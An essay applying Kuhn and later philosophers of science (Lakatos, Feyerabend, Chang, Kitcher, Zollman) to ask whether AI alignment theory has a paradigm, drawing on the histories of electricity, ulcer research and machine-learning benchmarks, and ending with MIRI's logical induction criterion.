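Comparisons with alignment theory depend on a generalization Kuhn drew from cases like these. He wrote that the period before a paradigm is regularly marked by "frequent and deep debates over legitimate methods, problems, and standards of solution". He found such debates in early optics and electricity, and thought they played an even larger part in seventeenth-century chemistry and early nineteenth-century geology.

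Alignment theorists have debates of this kind, but that alone does not show that their field is at an early stage, because Kuhn added that the same debates return whenever an established paradigm comes under attack. Physicists argued about the standards of their science over Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism, and again over quantum mechanics. Agent foundations resembles these cases in that its founders started from an established theory of rational agents and argued that it fails for agents embedded in the world. However, most economists and statisticians who use that theory do not think it is in crisis.

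Kuhn also thought that while schools compete, evidence of progress is very hard to find except within each school. Progress within a school is almost guaranteed, because a creative group counts any work it regards as a success as an addition to what it has achieved. He remarked that people who say philosophy makes no progress mean that there are still Aristotelians, not that Aristotelianism has stood still. A program's list of its own achievements is therefore poor evidence about the state of its field, since one would expect such a list whether the field was fragmented or thriving.

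Members of these fields often argue about whether their field is a science and look for a definition to settle the question. Kuhn suspected that they were really asking why their field did not advance as physics does. Judging by the history of the natural sciences, he expected the worry to end when the groups agree about their past and present accomplishments. He noted that economists argued less about their status than some other social scientists did, and asked whether this was because they knew better what science is or because they agreed more about economics. Arguments about whether alignment is "pre-paradigmatic" may be of the same kind. If so, they might end once there are a few results that everyone accepts, but a better definition of the word will not end them.

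### What Kuhn changed in 1969

The electrical story illustrates Kuhn's distinction between schools without a paradigm and a science with one. In the 1962 preface he called this distinction much too schematic and admitted that each of the early schools follows something much like a paradigm. He also allowed that two paradigms can coexist peacefully in a mature science, though he thought this was rare.

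In the 1969 postscript, Kuhn revised this account. All scientific communities, including the early schools, have a paradigm in the broad sense, which he called the disciplinary matrix. When a field matures, its members acquire a different kind of paradigm, one that lets them identify challenging puzzles, gives them clues to the solutions, and guarantees that a really clever researcher will succeed. The fluid theorists of 1740 shared a picture of electricity and a set of favorite experiments, which led them to the Leyden jar, but they had no such guarantee when they worked on attraction and repulsion.

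This revision weakens the common inference that alignment theory has no paradigm because its programs have different standards of success. Each program may have its own paradigm. To tell whether that paradigm is of the mature kind, one has to look at how the program's members work, especially whether they can regularly solve the problems they set themselves, rather than at whether other programs have different standards.

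Kuhn later estimated that the communities that produce and check scientific knowledge typically have perhaps a hundred members, and sometimes significantly fewer. Able scientists often belong to several, and a revolution may matter only to a community of fewer than twenty-five people. A program in alignment theory with a few dozen contributors could therefore be a community in Kuhn's sense.

The field as a whole, however, may not be a single community. Kuhn conceded that he had treated "electricity" and "heat" as names of communities because they were names of subjects. The physics community formed only in the mid-nineteenth century, when parts of the mathematics and natural philosophy communities merged. People studied heat for a long time without forming a group that specialized in it. "Alignment" could likewise name a subject that several communities study for different reasons.

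By 1969 Kuhn used "schools" to mean communities that approach the same subject from incompatible viewpoints. Astronomers and botanists have different standards, but they aren't rival schools because they are trying to answer different questions. Whether two alignment programs are rivals depends on how one describes their problems. If the problem is to make powerful AI safe, ARC's attempt to define explanations of neural networks competes with Wentworth's theory of natural abstractions for money and people. If each is trying to answer its own narrower question, both could succeed, and one could use the other's answer.

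Kuhn used the same reasoning to answer critics who pointed out that scientists had disagreed for centuries about what matter is. He accepted the history but denied that it contradicted him. Until about 1920, he said, no community specialized in the theory of matter, though many used some version of it as a tool. Even within one community, members need to agree only on what their work requires, so chemists could share their laws of proportion while disputing whether atoms existed.

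Some disagreements in alignment theory may be equally harmless. Two theorists can hold different views about what an agent is and still use the same theorem. If they disagree about whether a theorem about ideal agents is worth having, the disagreement is more serious because they will not build on the same results.

The revision also has drawbacks. If every school has a paradigm, "pre-paradigmatic" is a misleading name, and the remaining test is hard to apply from outside because members of a program can ensure regular success by choosing easy problems. Other groups' reactions are therefore still useful evidence about a program, although a difference in standards no longer settles whether it has a paradigm.

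### Fields that inherit their standards

Not every science began with competing schools. Kuhn mentioned in passing that fields such as biochemistry arose when mature specialties divided and recombined. He did not explain how this works, but presumably the first biochemists could rely on methods and standards that chemists and biologists had already established, so they did not need someone like Franklin to unite competing schools.

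Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out which computations a trained neural network performs. Sharkey (2025) argues in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* that the field took almost all its concepts, methods and standards from computational neuroscience and from connectionism, an older tradition that models the mind with artificial networks. Interpretability researchers look for the inputs that make an artificial neuron respond most strongly, much as David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel did with real neurons in 1959. They switch off parts of a network, as neuroscientists cool or burn parts of a brain. They also value the same sort of finding. In 2005 neuroscientists reported a neuron that responded to Jennifer Aniston, and in 2021 interpretability researchers reported an artificial one that responded to Donald Trump.

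Sharkey also describes smaller paradigms within the field. Until about 2021, researchers could contribute by showing that a network contained some structure people could understand. Then they had to deal with neurons that respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation was that a network can represent more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature across many neurons. From 2022 researchers tried to separate such features with sparse dictionary learning, a technique already familiar in neuroscience. By mid-2025 Sharkey thought this approach was in crisis too. Its users had no satisfactory definition of a feature, and what looked like one feature could split into several in a larger dictionary.

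Sharkey's history shows that interpretability researchers built on earlier work, but it does not quite establish that their field grew out of mature fields, as biochemistry did. Sharkey himself writes that computational neuroscience has not made a huge amount of progress. Some of the inherited methods are also very general. One commenter on his essay objected that almost every science has experiments in which researchers turn something up or down to see what changes.

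Daniel Tan had taken the opposite view in *mech interp lacks good paradigms* (2024). He cites a well-known argument that neuroscientists' usual techniques would fail to reveal how a microprocessor works, even though people fully understand its design. This is a problem for anyone who relies on inheritance, because interpretability researchers inherited those techniques. Tan also overstates Kuhn's position when he attributes to him the view that all research in a pre-paradigmatic field is fact-gathering, mostly at random. Kuhn wrote that early fact-gathering is much closer to random than later research, and the fluid theorists he describes found the Leyden jar by following a theory.

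Sharkey concedes that whether the field has a paradigm depends on where one places it. As a branch of neuroscience, it has one, but as a branch of machine learning, it could reasonably count as pre-paradigmatic, since its members are still trying to get other machine-learning researchers to accept its facts and methods. Adam Shai suggested in reply that people who call the field pre-paradigmatic probably mean only that it has no good paradigm. If so, they and Sharkey disagree less than they seem to, because Kuhn's 1969 revision also separates having a paradigm from having one that reliably leads to solutions.

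Programs in alignment theory could inherit standards in the same way, and some of their parent fields are much more mature than computational neuroscience. Kosoy's agenda draws on computational learning theory, and theoretical work on debate draws on complexity theory. But programs with different parent fields would inherit different standards, so each might be mature in its own terms while its members were still unable to judge the others' work.

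### Explaining a frame or solving a problem

In *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* (2021), John Wentworth advises researchers to explain their frame, meaning their basic way of looking at the problem, and quotes Kuhn's description of optics before Newton in support. He argues that doing so makes them more likely to get funding and useful responses, and that the discussion spreads ideas and eventually creates a paradigm.

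His critics reject the second reason. They think a paradigm begins when one school produces a result that impresses the others, because the result shows that at least part of that school's frame was correct. They deny that people with different frames create a paradigm by talking until they settle on a mixture of all the frames.

The electrical case supports the critics' view of what ends the contest between schools. Electricians had read and answered one another for years before Franklin without reducing the number of theories. In the passage Wentworth quotes, Kuhn describes constant explanation as something researchers must do when they share no paradigm, and he does not suggest that it leads to one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reads him the same way. It says that arguments about fundamentals take energy a school could have spent on its own research, and that the other schools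 lose adherents when one school solves shared problems impressively.

The critics advise asking other schools what they consider important and then solving that, but this advice fits the case of electricity less well. In 1740 no electrician could have listed the Leyden jar among the important problems, because nobody had built one. The people who invented it were pursuing their own framework, even though that framework failed to explain many known facts. Once the jar existed, every school had a reason to care about it, since anyone could make one and feel the shock.

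Franklin also had to explain his terms, because the claim that a charged jar contains no extra fluid makes sense only to a reader who understands what he meant by positive and negative. According to Kuhn, an impressive result becomes a paradigm only if it also leaves the people it attracts with plenty of problems to solve. A theorist who settles a question completely may win the admiration of rival groups without giving them a reason to join her.

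The Leyden jar gave everyone the same shock, whatever they believed about electricity. Alignment theorists who are mainly concerned with future AI systems have no such object to show one another. A mathematical problem that researchers in several programs recognize as their own might take its place. A striking experiment on an existing model might also do so, but only if the researchers agree that the model is evidence about the systems they worry about.

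### Four tests

The electrical case suggests four questions to ask about the programs in alignment theory.

1. Do the groups name the same solved problems? One should put this to each group separately and ask for particular results, because people who agree that a field has made progress may be thinking of different work. By the 1760s, electricians with different views of the electrical fluid could all have named the Leyden jar.

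2. Do their disputes concern answers or standards? The dispute over one or two fluids was about an answer. Both sides soon agreed that no experiment could tell the two versions apart, and they went on accepting the same solutions. The earlier dispute over whether the rebound of chaff was an electrical effect concerned what a theory of electricity had to explain.

3. Can outsiders recognize a program's success? It is not enough for them to confirm that a proof is correct. They also have to see which problem it solves and why the problem mattered. Nor is it enough for them to find a plan reasonable. In a comment under his guide, Wentworth reported a conversation with Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher. They expected to rank grant applications very differently and still to agree for the most part about which ones deserved money, since each would pay for work based on views that he thought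 plausible but probably wrong. That was a guess about how they would judge proposals, at a time when money was plentiful, and they might not have agreed so well about finished results. Another commenter there wrote that some well-known researchers in other fields stay out of AI safety because they find progress in it hard to measure.

4. Does a success draw people from rival groups? This is the most demanding test, and a slow one, because many of Franklin's converts were newcomers who had no earlier school to abandon. People also move for money or fashion, so it matters whether they start to use the result in their own work. A negative answer is hard to interpret on its own. If two programs study different questions, members of each may recognize and use the other's successes without anyone changing sides, which is what one would expect under a pluralism of methods. If the programs claim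 to be solving the same problem and their members neither move nor use one another's results, fragmentation is the more likely explanation.

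## When several standards can coexist usefully

Researchers studying electricity in the 1740s benefited from their disagreements, because only one of their groups had a reason to try the experiments that led to the Leyden jar. Philosophers who defend plurality in science generalize from episodes like this. They differ in how much they expect rival groups to have in common, and whether their arguments apply to alignment theory depends on that expectation.

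### Fields with too many paradigms

Masterman, in her essay for Lakatos and Musgrave's collection, thought that Kuhn's account of immature science failed to distinguish several conditions of a field. In what she called non-paradigm science, people are only beginning to think about some aspect of the world. They collect whatever facts are easy to get, and their work is barely distinguishable from philosophy. In multiple-paradigm science, a field has too many paradigms. Each technique defines a sub-field where people solve puzzles and may build quite advanced technology. She used the term dual-paradigm science for the crisis just before a revolution, when two paradigms compete to dominate a field.

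Masterman put the psychological, social and information sciences of her day in the multiple-paradigm group. She argued that each of their sub-fields was full science by Kuhn's criteria, but was plainly narrower and more trivial than the subject people had set out to understand. The definitions that came with the techniques also clashed. She called the result local progress without long-run progress. For example, one psychologist might define learning by how fast a rat gets through a maze, and another by how many words a person can recall. Both could run good experiments for years without finding out much about learning in general.

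In her view, the condition ends when someone invents a deeper but cruder paradigm that gives a more central insight into the field. The shallower paradigms then collapse or become attached to the new one. She admitted that nobody can tell in advance whether several lines of research will converge like this.

Her description improves on Kuhn's 1969 revision, in which he granted every school a paradigm but said little about fields where several schools succeed separately. It also suggests that every program in alignment theory could be doing respectable science while the field as a whole gets no closer to safe AI.

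### Rivals as critics

Masterman thought a field should outgrow plurality. Paul Feyerabend, Kuhn's colleague at Berkeley, wanted scientists to keep inventing rival theories even when the current one works well. He called this the principle of proliferation and argued that scientists need a rival theory to discover some of the facts that refute an existing one.

His favorite example was Brownian motion, the endless jittering of a tiny particle in water. In the strict form of the second law of thermodynamics, nothing can keep drawing motion from the heat of surroundings that are all at one temperature, yet the particle seems to do just that. To prove it directly, an experimenter would have had to trace every turn of the particle's path and measure the minute heat the water lost, which nobody could do. The rival kinetic theory, in which water consists of moving molecules, offered an indirect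 route. Einstein used it in 1905 to calculate how far a particle of radius a should drift along one direction in time t:

⟨x²⟩ = RTt / (3πηaN)

Here ⟨x²⟩ is the average squared distance, R the gas constant, T the temperature, η the water's viscosity, and N the number of molecules in a mole. Jean Perrin's measurements fitted the formula, and physicists came to accept that the second law holds only statistically.

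Feyerabend asked rival groups to share very little, and thought their theories might not even have a common vocabulary. But Perrin's result depended on more agreement than that. Supporters of both theories could read his microscope and clock and see that the particle had moved as far as Einstein calculated.

Feyerabend also believed in tenacity, sticking with a promising theory despite its difficulties. He thought tenacity and proliferation go on side by side, whereas Kuhn had assumed they alternate. He complained that Kuhn's description of puzzle-solving fits organized crime just as well, since safe-breakers also learn from earlier successes and blame the burglar when a job fails. Telling science from crime requires asking what the puzzles are for, a question Feyerabend thought Kuhn had neglected.

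Lakatos also wanted competition, but with a way to judge the competing research programs. He described a program as having a core of assumptions that its members refuse to give up and a belt of auxiliary assumptions that they adjust when a prediction fails. The program is progressive if these adjustments lead to new predictions and some of them come true. It is degenerating if the adjustments only explain failures after they happen. Lakatos regarded Kuhn's normal science as a program that had achieved a monopoly, and he thought it should face competition as soon as possible.

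One of his cases was William Prout's claim of 1815 that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole multiples of hydrogen's. Chlorine came out at about 35.5 however carefully chemists purified it. Prout's followers blamed the methods of purification, which must have looked like an excuse for most of a century. Then physicists discovered that ordinary chlorine is a mixture of two kinds of atom, which the chemists' methods could not separate. About 76 percent of the atoms have a weight close to 35 and the rest are close to 37:

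0.76 × 35 + 0.24 × 37 ≈ 35.5

In Lakatos's scheme, rival research programs can have quite different core assumptions if their members agree on which predictions are new and which came true. Feyerabend objected that scientists can never tell from this record of predictions when to quit a program. If a program can recover after ninety years, its members can always ask for more time.

### Arguing about aims

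Feyerabend and Lakatos both say more about rival theories than about rival aims, which Larry Laudan took up in *Science and Values* (1984). Kuhn had often written as if theories, methods and standards come as a package. If they do, two people with different packages share no premises to argue from. Laudan replied that scientists usually change one part at a time and use the parts they still agree on to argue about the rest.

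He described two ways of criticizing an aim. One is to show that nobody can achieve it, that it is too vague to pursue, or that nobody could tell whether they had achieved it. The other is to show that the people who profess the aim admire work that does not serve it. For example, many eighteenth-century followers of Newton professed to want a science without speculation about unobservable things. Franklin's electrical fluid was unobservable, but electricians were not going to give it up. Over the following decades, writers on method changed the official aim to fit a success they already recognized, and came to accept that one may propose an unobservable cause and test it by its consequences.

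So on Laudan's account, rivals only need to agree on something that bears on their dispute, and it can be something different each time. Two theorists who disagree about whether alignment requires a mathematical proof of safety might still agree on what existing proofs assume, and could ask how anyone would check those assumptions for a real system. But Laudan drew his cases from sciences with many accepted results. Groups that disagree about aims, methods and results at once may have no agreement to start from.

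### Toleration and interaction

Hasok Chang, a philosopher and historian of chemistry, made the fullest recent case for plurality in *Is Water H₂O?* (2012). He distinguishes the benefits of tolerating several approaches from those of letting them interact.

Tolerating several approaches protects a community if one fails, because nobody knows beforehand which will work. Different approaches can also cover different parts of a subject or serve different aims. Even when they serve the same aim, Chang thinks having several good answers can be better than having one. The groups don't need to talk to one another for any of this, but they do need a share of the funding and enough restraint not to force each other out of the field.

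Interaction between approaches brings competition, but it also lets scientists combine approaches and borrow results. Satellite navigation is one of Chang's examples of combining. Engineers use Newton's mechanics for the orbits, quantum physics for the atomic clocks and relativity to correct the clocks, although physicists have never fitted these theories into a single one. Chemists in the 1770s borrowed results despite a deeper disagreement. Joseph Priestley heated a red ash of mercury and got a gas in which candles burned brilliantly. He understood it as air without phlogiston, the substance that burning bodies were supposed to give off. Lavoisier repeated the experiment, named the gas oxygen and made it central to the theory that replaced Priestley's.

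Groups can borrow from each other only if each can see that the other has achieved something, even if they describe it differently. Lavoisier had to recognize Priestley's gas, though he did not need Priestley's theory. Pluralism of methods in alignment theory means something close to this. Toleration, by contrast, is compatible with complete fragmentation, so a field whose researchers ignore each other's programs may get only part of what Chang promises.

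### Dividing the labor

The insurance argument is the one most likely to appeal to a funder, and Kitcher (1990) gave it a mathematical form in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*. He imagines that the evidence favors phlogiston over Lavoisier's chemistry by 0.51 to 0.49 until noon on April 23, 1787, when an experiment reverses the numbers. If all chemists are rational and hear the news, they all switch theories. Kitcher thinks this community is badly run, because everyone works on the same theory when the evidence barely favors it. The community would do better if some chemists were slower to see the merits of the new theory. He adds that even if Priestley was unreasonable to go on defending phlogiston, it was no bad thing for chemistry that he did.

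Kitcher's model is about N scientists who want the structure of a molecule and can choose between two methods. If n of them use the better method, their chance of success is p₁(1 − e^(−kn)), and the others have a chance of p₂(1 − e^(−k(N−n))). The numbers p₁ and p₂ are the chances each method would have with unlimited workers, and k measures how quickly extra workers help. At the best division, one more worker would add as much to either method, which gives:

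n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

A community should send someone to the weaker method whenever ln p₁ − ln p₂ is less than kN, where p₁ and p₂ measure the promise of the stronger and weaker methods, k measures how quickly extra workers help, and N is the number of workers. So it should divide if it is large, if extra workers help quickly, or if the methods are nearly equal in promise. But scientists who each pick the method with the better prospects will all pick the same one.

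An illustration with made-up numbers shows what the argument depends on. It uses simpler curves than Kitcher's, and it treats the two methods as independent, whereas Kitcher simplified his algebra by assuming that they never both succeed. Ten chemists can use X-ray crystallography or build models of the molecule by hand. If n of them use crystallography, they succeed with probability 0.8n/(n + 2). If m of them build models, they succeed with probability 0.5m/(m + 2). With all ten on crystallography, the chance is 8/12, or 0.667. With seven on crystallography and three on models, the separate chances are 0.6222 and 0.3, and the chance that at least one group succeeds is:

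1 − (1 − 0.6222)(1 − 0.3) = 0.736

| Crystallographers and model-builders | Either answer counts | Only crystallography counts | Only model-building counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0 |
| 9 and 1 | 0.712 | 0.655 | 0.167 |
| 7 and 3 | 0.736 | 0.622 | 0.300 |
| 5 and 5 | 0.724 | 0.571 | 0.357 |
| 0 and 10 | 0.417 | 0 | 0.417 |

Seven and three is the best division if everyone accepts an answer from either group. But suppose the crystallographers count a structure as solved only when someone has derived it from the photographs. By their standard, the chance of success is 0.622 with this division and 0.667 with all ten people on their method, so they would want all ten. Equally strict model-builders would want all ten on theirs.

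So this argument for diverse methods depends on all parties being able to recognize success. Kitcher explicitly assumes that any answer is "recognizably either correct or incorrect". That is fair for the structure of a molecule, because other chemists can check the consequences of a proposed structure.

The assumption also supports his argument that vanity and greed can improve the division of labor. If a successful method wins a prize for one of its users, chosen at random, each of the seven crystallographers in the illustration has a chance of 0.622/7, or about 0.089. One who switched to model-building would have a chance of 0.333/4, or about 0.083, so she stays. Each of the three model-builders has a chance of 0.1 and would have only 0.08 as an eighth crystallographer, so they stay too. Selfish chemists therefore settle on the division that is best for everyone. But if the prize committee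 consists of crystallographers who reject models, nobody will build any. Grants and jobs in alignment theory can spread people across programs in this way only if those who award them can recognize success in more than one program.

Kitcher treats the choice between theories in the same spirit. There the community hopes to reach a "conclusive state", in which one theory has overcome its anomalies and the other has not, despite a fair chance. Let u₁ be the value of having everyone on the true theory from the start, and u₂ the smaller value of finding out later which theory is true. If q₁ and q₂ are the theories' probabilities, and p is the chance that a true theory will overcome its anomalies, then under his assumptions it is better to divide when:

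p u₂ > (q₁ − q₂) u₁

When the evidence is split 0.51 to 0.49, the right-hand side is only 0.02u₁, so even a small chance of a clear result justifies pursuing both theories. But if each theory's supporters define anomalies differently, both groups may claim to have reached the conclusive state.

Later modelers gave the scientists in such models less information but kept the common scale. The University of Pennsylvania's *Division of Cognitive Labor* describes one alternative, in which scientists explore a landscape of possible approaches that they do not know in advance. The height of each point represents how much a scientist would learn there, and it is the same for every scientist.

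### Diversity that ends

Kitcher's model shows why a community should divide but barely explains how it comes together again. Kevin Zollman, another philosopher of science, studied both using a case from medicine. In the first half of the twentieth century, doctors had two explanations of stomach ulcers, bacteria and excess acid. In 1954 a prominent gastroenterologist named Palmer reported that biopsies from more than 1,000 patients showed no bacteria living in the stomach. Most researchers gave up on bacteria for about twenty years. But Palmer had used a stain that does not show the bacterium well. Robin Warren saw it in 1979 with a different stain, and his colleague Barry Marshall swallowed some, fell ill, and cured himself with antibiotics. Too many researchers had accepted Palmer's result at once, though none of them had been unreasonable.

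In Zollman's model, each scientist keeps choosing between two methods whose chances of success she does not know, like a gambler in front of two slot machines. She tries the one she thinks is better 1,000 times, and she reports the number of successes to the colleagues with whom she is linked. Suppose that her initial opinion of a method is equivalent to having seen a successes and b failures. After she has seen s successes in t further attempts, by herself or her colleagues, she estimates its chance of success as:

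(a + s) / (a + b + t)

In Zollman's model, scientists don't try a method that looks worse, so if they all abandon the better one after a run of bad luck, they get no more evidence about it and never go back. Scientists who see only some of one another's results are more likely to avoid this trap, because a few of them keep using the method that the others have dropped. Stubborn initial opinions have a similar effect. But when Zollman combined stubbornness with limited communication, the community stayed divided indefinitely and did not converge on the truth, so he concluded that diversity is valuable only if it is temporary.

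These scientists disagree about which method is better but agree about what happened in each trial, so everyone who sees a report adds the same number of successes, s, to her total. Suppose instead that one doctor counts every patient whose pain goes away as a success, while another counts only those whose ulcer does not return. At a 1978 meeting, gastroenterologists heard that the usual treatments controlled ulcers without curing them. The first doctor would still have had a high s for acid control, and the second a low one. Their estimates would not have converged, however many more reports they saw.

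Even a shared idea of a cure was not always enough to get a treatment accepted. John Lykoudis, a Greek doctor, treated ulcer patients with antibiotics from 1958 and by all reports did very well. He could not get his results published, and the authorities eventually fined him.

The practical lesson from the model is uncertain. Other philosophers have varied such models and concluded that asking scientists to communicate less is poor advice. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues more broadly that many mechanisms, from habit to noisy communication, improve a group's solutions by keeping several under consideration for longer. *How should we promote transient diversity in science?* (2023) warns that the same mechanisms do harm when they stop a community from agreeing promptly on a successful theory. A funder could have both openness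 and variety by paying people to stay with different approaches while everyone publishes everything.

### When the goal itself is unclear

In each of these models, one answer is right or one method works better. Alignment theorists disagree partly about what the question is, so the case for diversity may not hold for alignment theory.

AI researchers have a similar disagreement about intelligence, which Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, trace through the field's methods. Realists believe that intelligence is a single capacity that any system has to some degree. The best-known formula of this kind, from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, scores an agent π by adding up how well it does in every environment μ, with a weight w for each:

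Υ(π) = Σ w_μ V_μ^π

Pluralists think there are many capacities, each tied to a setting, so they see no point in adding them up. A desert ant finds its way home by keeping track of distances and directions, a method that would be hopeless in a forest. When larger AI models do better on many tests, realists see progress toward general intelligence, while pluralists see separate improvements on particular tests. More test results will not end this dispute. Oldenburg and colleagues recommend that researchers state their assumptions so they can at least tell which disagreements are about evidence.

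Kitcher's most general definition, which he sets aside to keep the mathematics simple, offers one defense of diversity under these conditions. Under this definition, every scientist can want something different for the community, and a new division of labor is still an improvement if it raises the chance of achieving each of their goals. That could happen if work toward one goal produces tools that people with another goal can use, as Lavoisier used Priestley's gas.

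A different defense starts from doubt about one's own standard. Suppose the crystallographers in the illustration admit a chance r that a structure from a model would be a real solution after all. Sending one of the ten to build models then gives them:

1 − (1 − 0.6545)(1 − 0.1667r)

This is more than 0.667 when r is above about 0.21. To justify sending three, r must be above about 0.39. So researchers can have a reason to support some of a rival's work without accepting the rival's standard, as long as they take seriously the possibility that the rival is right about what a solution is.

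However, the calculation counts a solution that might be real as a benefit without including a way to find out whether it is. If nobody ever finds out, the community has several candidates and no reason to rely on one over another, which is little help to a company deciding whether to release a system. The defense therefore works best for a field whose members are also trying to settle what they want. Sometimes the research helps them do so, as the Leyden jar did when it gave every group of electricians something new to explain.

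### Should a field enforce agreement?

Some people conclude that a field with unclear goals needs more discipline. Jeffrey Pfeffer, a Stanford professor, argued this about organization studies, his own field, in *Barriers to the Advance of Organizational Science* (1993). Researchers in the field borrow from economics, psychology and sociology, and agree on little. Pfeffer collected evidence that fields with more agreement do better in several ways, including in getting money from their universities. He admired how leading economists kept control of their field's journals and appointments, and he urged his colleagues to let an elite decide which questions and methods were important and enforce those decisions. Otherwise, he feared, economists or some other well-organized group would take over the field.

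John Van Maanen, an ethnographer at MIT, answered Pfeffer in *Style as Theory* (1995), in harsh terms for an academic journal. He thought that Pfeffer misunderstood how science works and that the proposal was authoritarian. He argued that theories of organization persuade people partly through how they are written. His example was Karl Weick's essays, which are indirect and full of stories and had influenced the whole field. An elite that enforced a method would probably have kept such writing out.

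Pfeffer's evidence does not show whether fields get money because they agree, or whether they agree and get money because they have solved problems. Kuhn would have expected agreement to follow success, and a field that seeks agreement without first solving problems may get only obedience. Van Maanen's position also has a weakness, since an outsider with a budget can hardly compare two theories by their prose. Neither man could point to a result that the other would have accepted as decisive.

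### Benchmarks as a common standard

AI researchers were in much the same position before 1985, and a funder imposed a standard on them. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) traces this history through 45 interviews, archives, and a count of methods in 90,000 papers. The pioneers of the 1950s and 1960s had formed schools. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon imitated human problem-solving, John McCarthy relied on formal logic, Marvin Minsky expected intelligence to emerge from many simple modules, and Frank Rosenblatt built artificial neurons. They disagreed about what "intelligence" meant and whether a good theory should resemble the brain or be mathematically rigorous. McCarthy regretted that the schools had become "separate empires".

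DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, paid for most of this with few conditions. Its program managers often could not assess the work, and one source recalled that they judged presentations partly by how nervous the speaker seemed. In the middle of this period, Masterman listed the information sciences among the sciences with too many paradigms.

By the mid-1980s enthusiasm had collapsed, and the DARPA manager Allen Sears had only a small budget for speech recognition. He proposed a competition in which teams would run their programs on recordings they had not seen, and the program that transcribed the most words correctly would win the grant. All teams had to share their methods. This was the origin of the modern benchmark. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), a benchmark consists of a task, a standard dataset with part set aside for evaluation, a measure of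 success, and a public ranking.

In the first contest, in 1987, a statistical program from the company BBN narrowly beat a rule-based program from Carnegie Mellon University. A year later, against more teams, the statistical approach, which linguists had dismissed as "dumb engineering", won easily. Both sides could see which program had transcribed more words, although everyone knew that counting words was a crude measure because it ignores meaning. DARPA had created the kind of success that Kitcher's argument depends on without getting anyone to agree about intelligence.

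For about twenty-five years, researchers who shared this standard used a variety of methods. Decision trees, support vector machines, Bayesian methods and neural networks were each popular for a time, and reviewers still cared about qualities other than accuracy, such as how many examples a program needed to learn from. Then in 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won a well-known image-recognition contest with an error rate more than ten percentage points below its rivals'. It was much like a network from 1989, but it had 60 million adjustable numbers instead of 10,000. Andrew Gordon Wilson, a machine-learning researcher interviewed in *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), says that deep learning carried a stigma until striking results on a benchmark that people understood began to change minds. AlexNet therefore drew people away from rival groups, which is the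 hardest of the tests that the electrical case suggests.

Koch and Peterson argue that judging work by its accuracy led to a monoculture. When publication depends on having the highest accuracy, the safest plan is to improve the current winner slightly. After 2013, papers on deep learning multiplied while work on other methods stayed about level, so those methods' share of the field shrank. Some of them were easier to explain or needed less data. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, a related account, adds that researchers found it increasingly hard to judge opaque deep learning systems by anything except their scores.

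The benchmarks are not solely to blame, since the same standard had coexisted with many methods for decades. Koch and Peterson also point to cheap graphics processors, huge datasets, and technology companies that could afford both. Whether the field lost much is also open to dispute. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* concedes that benchmarks broke the rules of statistics, because everyone could reuse the test data, but credits them with making machine learning what it is. *Position* (2026) is more critical. It cites studies in which the choice of test set, or chance variation between training runs, mattered more than the advance a paper reported, so a standard that everyone can read may still measure the wrong thing.

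Pfeffer wanted an elite to prescribe questions and methods, whereas DARPA's experiment prescribed a task and left the method open, which let an unfashionable approach win. The episode complicates Kuhn's view that exemplars come before rules. Researchers did copy AlexNet as an exemplar, but they recognized its success by a written rule that outsiders had introduced a generation earlier.

DARPA could write that rule because it knew what it wanted and could check the results. A person can listen to a recording and count the mistakes in its transcript. A funder of alignment theory could write a similar rule for any part of the problem where someone already knows the right answer. Nobody knows how a system more capable than its makers will behave, so theorists still have to agree on what would count as a solution to that part.

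## What each theory program accepts as a solved problem

Each of the main programs in alignment theory has settled on its own standard for what counts as a solved problem. Some have published that standard. For others, the best evidence of it is the results that members treat as achievements, and Kuhn would have trusted this evidence more than a statement of aims.

### Agent foundations: a definition that ends a confusion

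Researchers at MIRI used to ask whether they could solve a problem with unlimited computing power. Chess was their model case. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a program could play perfectly by searching every possible continuation, although no computer could finish the search. After that, work on chess was about efficiency. For many questions about agents, MIRI's researchers thought nobody could write down even the impractical program, and they concluded that people were confused about those questions. They count such a problem as solved when someone gives a definition that removes the confusion, preferably with a proof that something satisfies it.

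Logical uncertainty was one such question. Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If φ is true, it follows logically from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2. In probability theory, a claim is at least as probable as anything that implies it, so a perfect Bayesian must then be as sure of φ as of 1 + 1 = 2, without computing any digits. A real reasoner who has not done the calculation should assign φ a probability of about 10 percent.

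Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues admitted in *Logical Induction* (2016) that it was unclear what would count as a satisfactory solution. Researchers had resorted to listing properties a good reasoner should have, some proposed as early as 1950. Garrabrant's group at MIRI looked for a single criterion that would imply most of the list.

They treat the reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in φ pays $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false, so a probability of 0.5 means that anyone may buy or sell the share for 50 cents. Meanwhile a slow process keeps publishing proved theorems. A "world" is an assignment of true or false to every sentence, and each new theorem eliminates some worlds. After n days, a trader's profit or loss in world W is:

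Σᵢ Σ_φ Tᵢ(φ) × [W(φ) − Pᵢ(φ)], for days i = 1 to n

Here Tᵢ(φ) is the number of shares in φ bought on day i (negative for sales), Pᵢ(φ) is that day's price, and W(φ) is 1 if φ is true in W and 0 otherwise. Each day has one such sum for every world that the theorems published by then do not rule out. A trader exploits the market if these sums have a lower bound but no upper bound. The logical induction criterion is that no trader exploits the market with a strategy computable in time polynomial in n.

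Suppose the reasoner keeps meeting pairs of claims like "this program outputs 0" and "this program outputs 1", and prices every claim at $0.90. A trader sells one share of each claim in a pair, for a total of $1.80. At most one of the claims can be true, so she will owe at most $1 and gain at least 80 cents. Until a theorem establishes that the claims exclude each other, both are true in some open world, where she loses 20 cents. She can limit this risk by holding only a few unresolved pairs at a time, and her gains over an endless series of pairs still have no limit. A reasoner who satisfies the criterion must therefore eventually learn to price such pairs sensibly, often well before anyone has run the programs.

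Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable reasoner of this kind exists. For any trader, one can find prices at which that trader has nothing to gain by trading. Their algorithm combines a growing list of traders into one "supertrader" and sets such prices for it each day.
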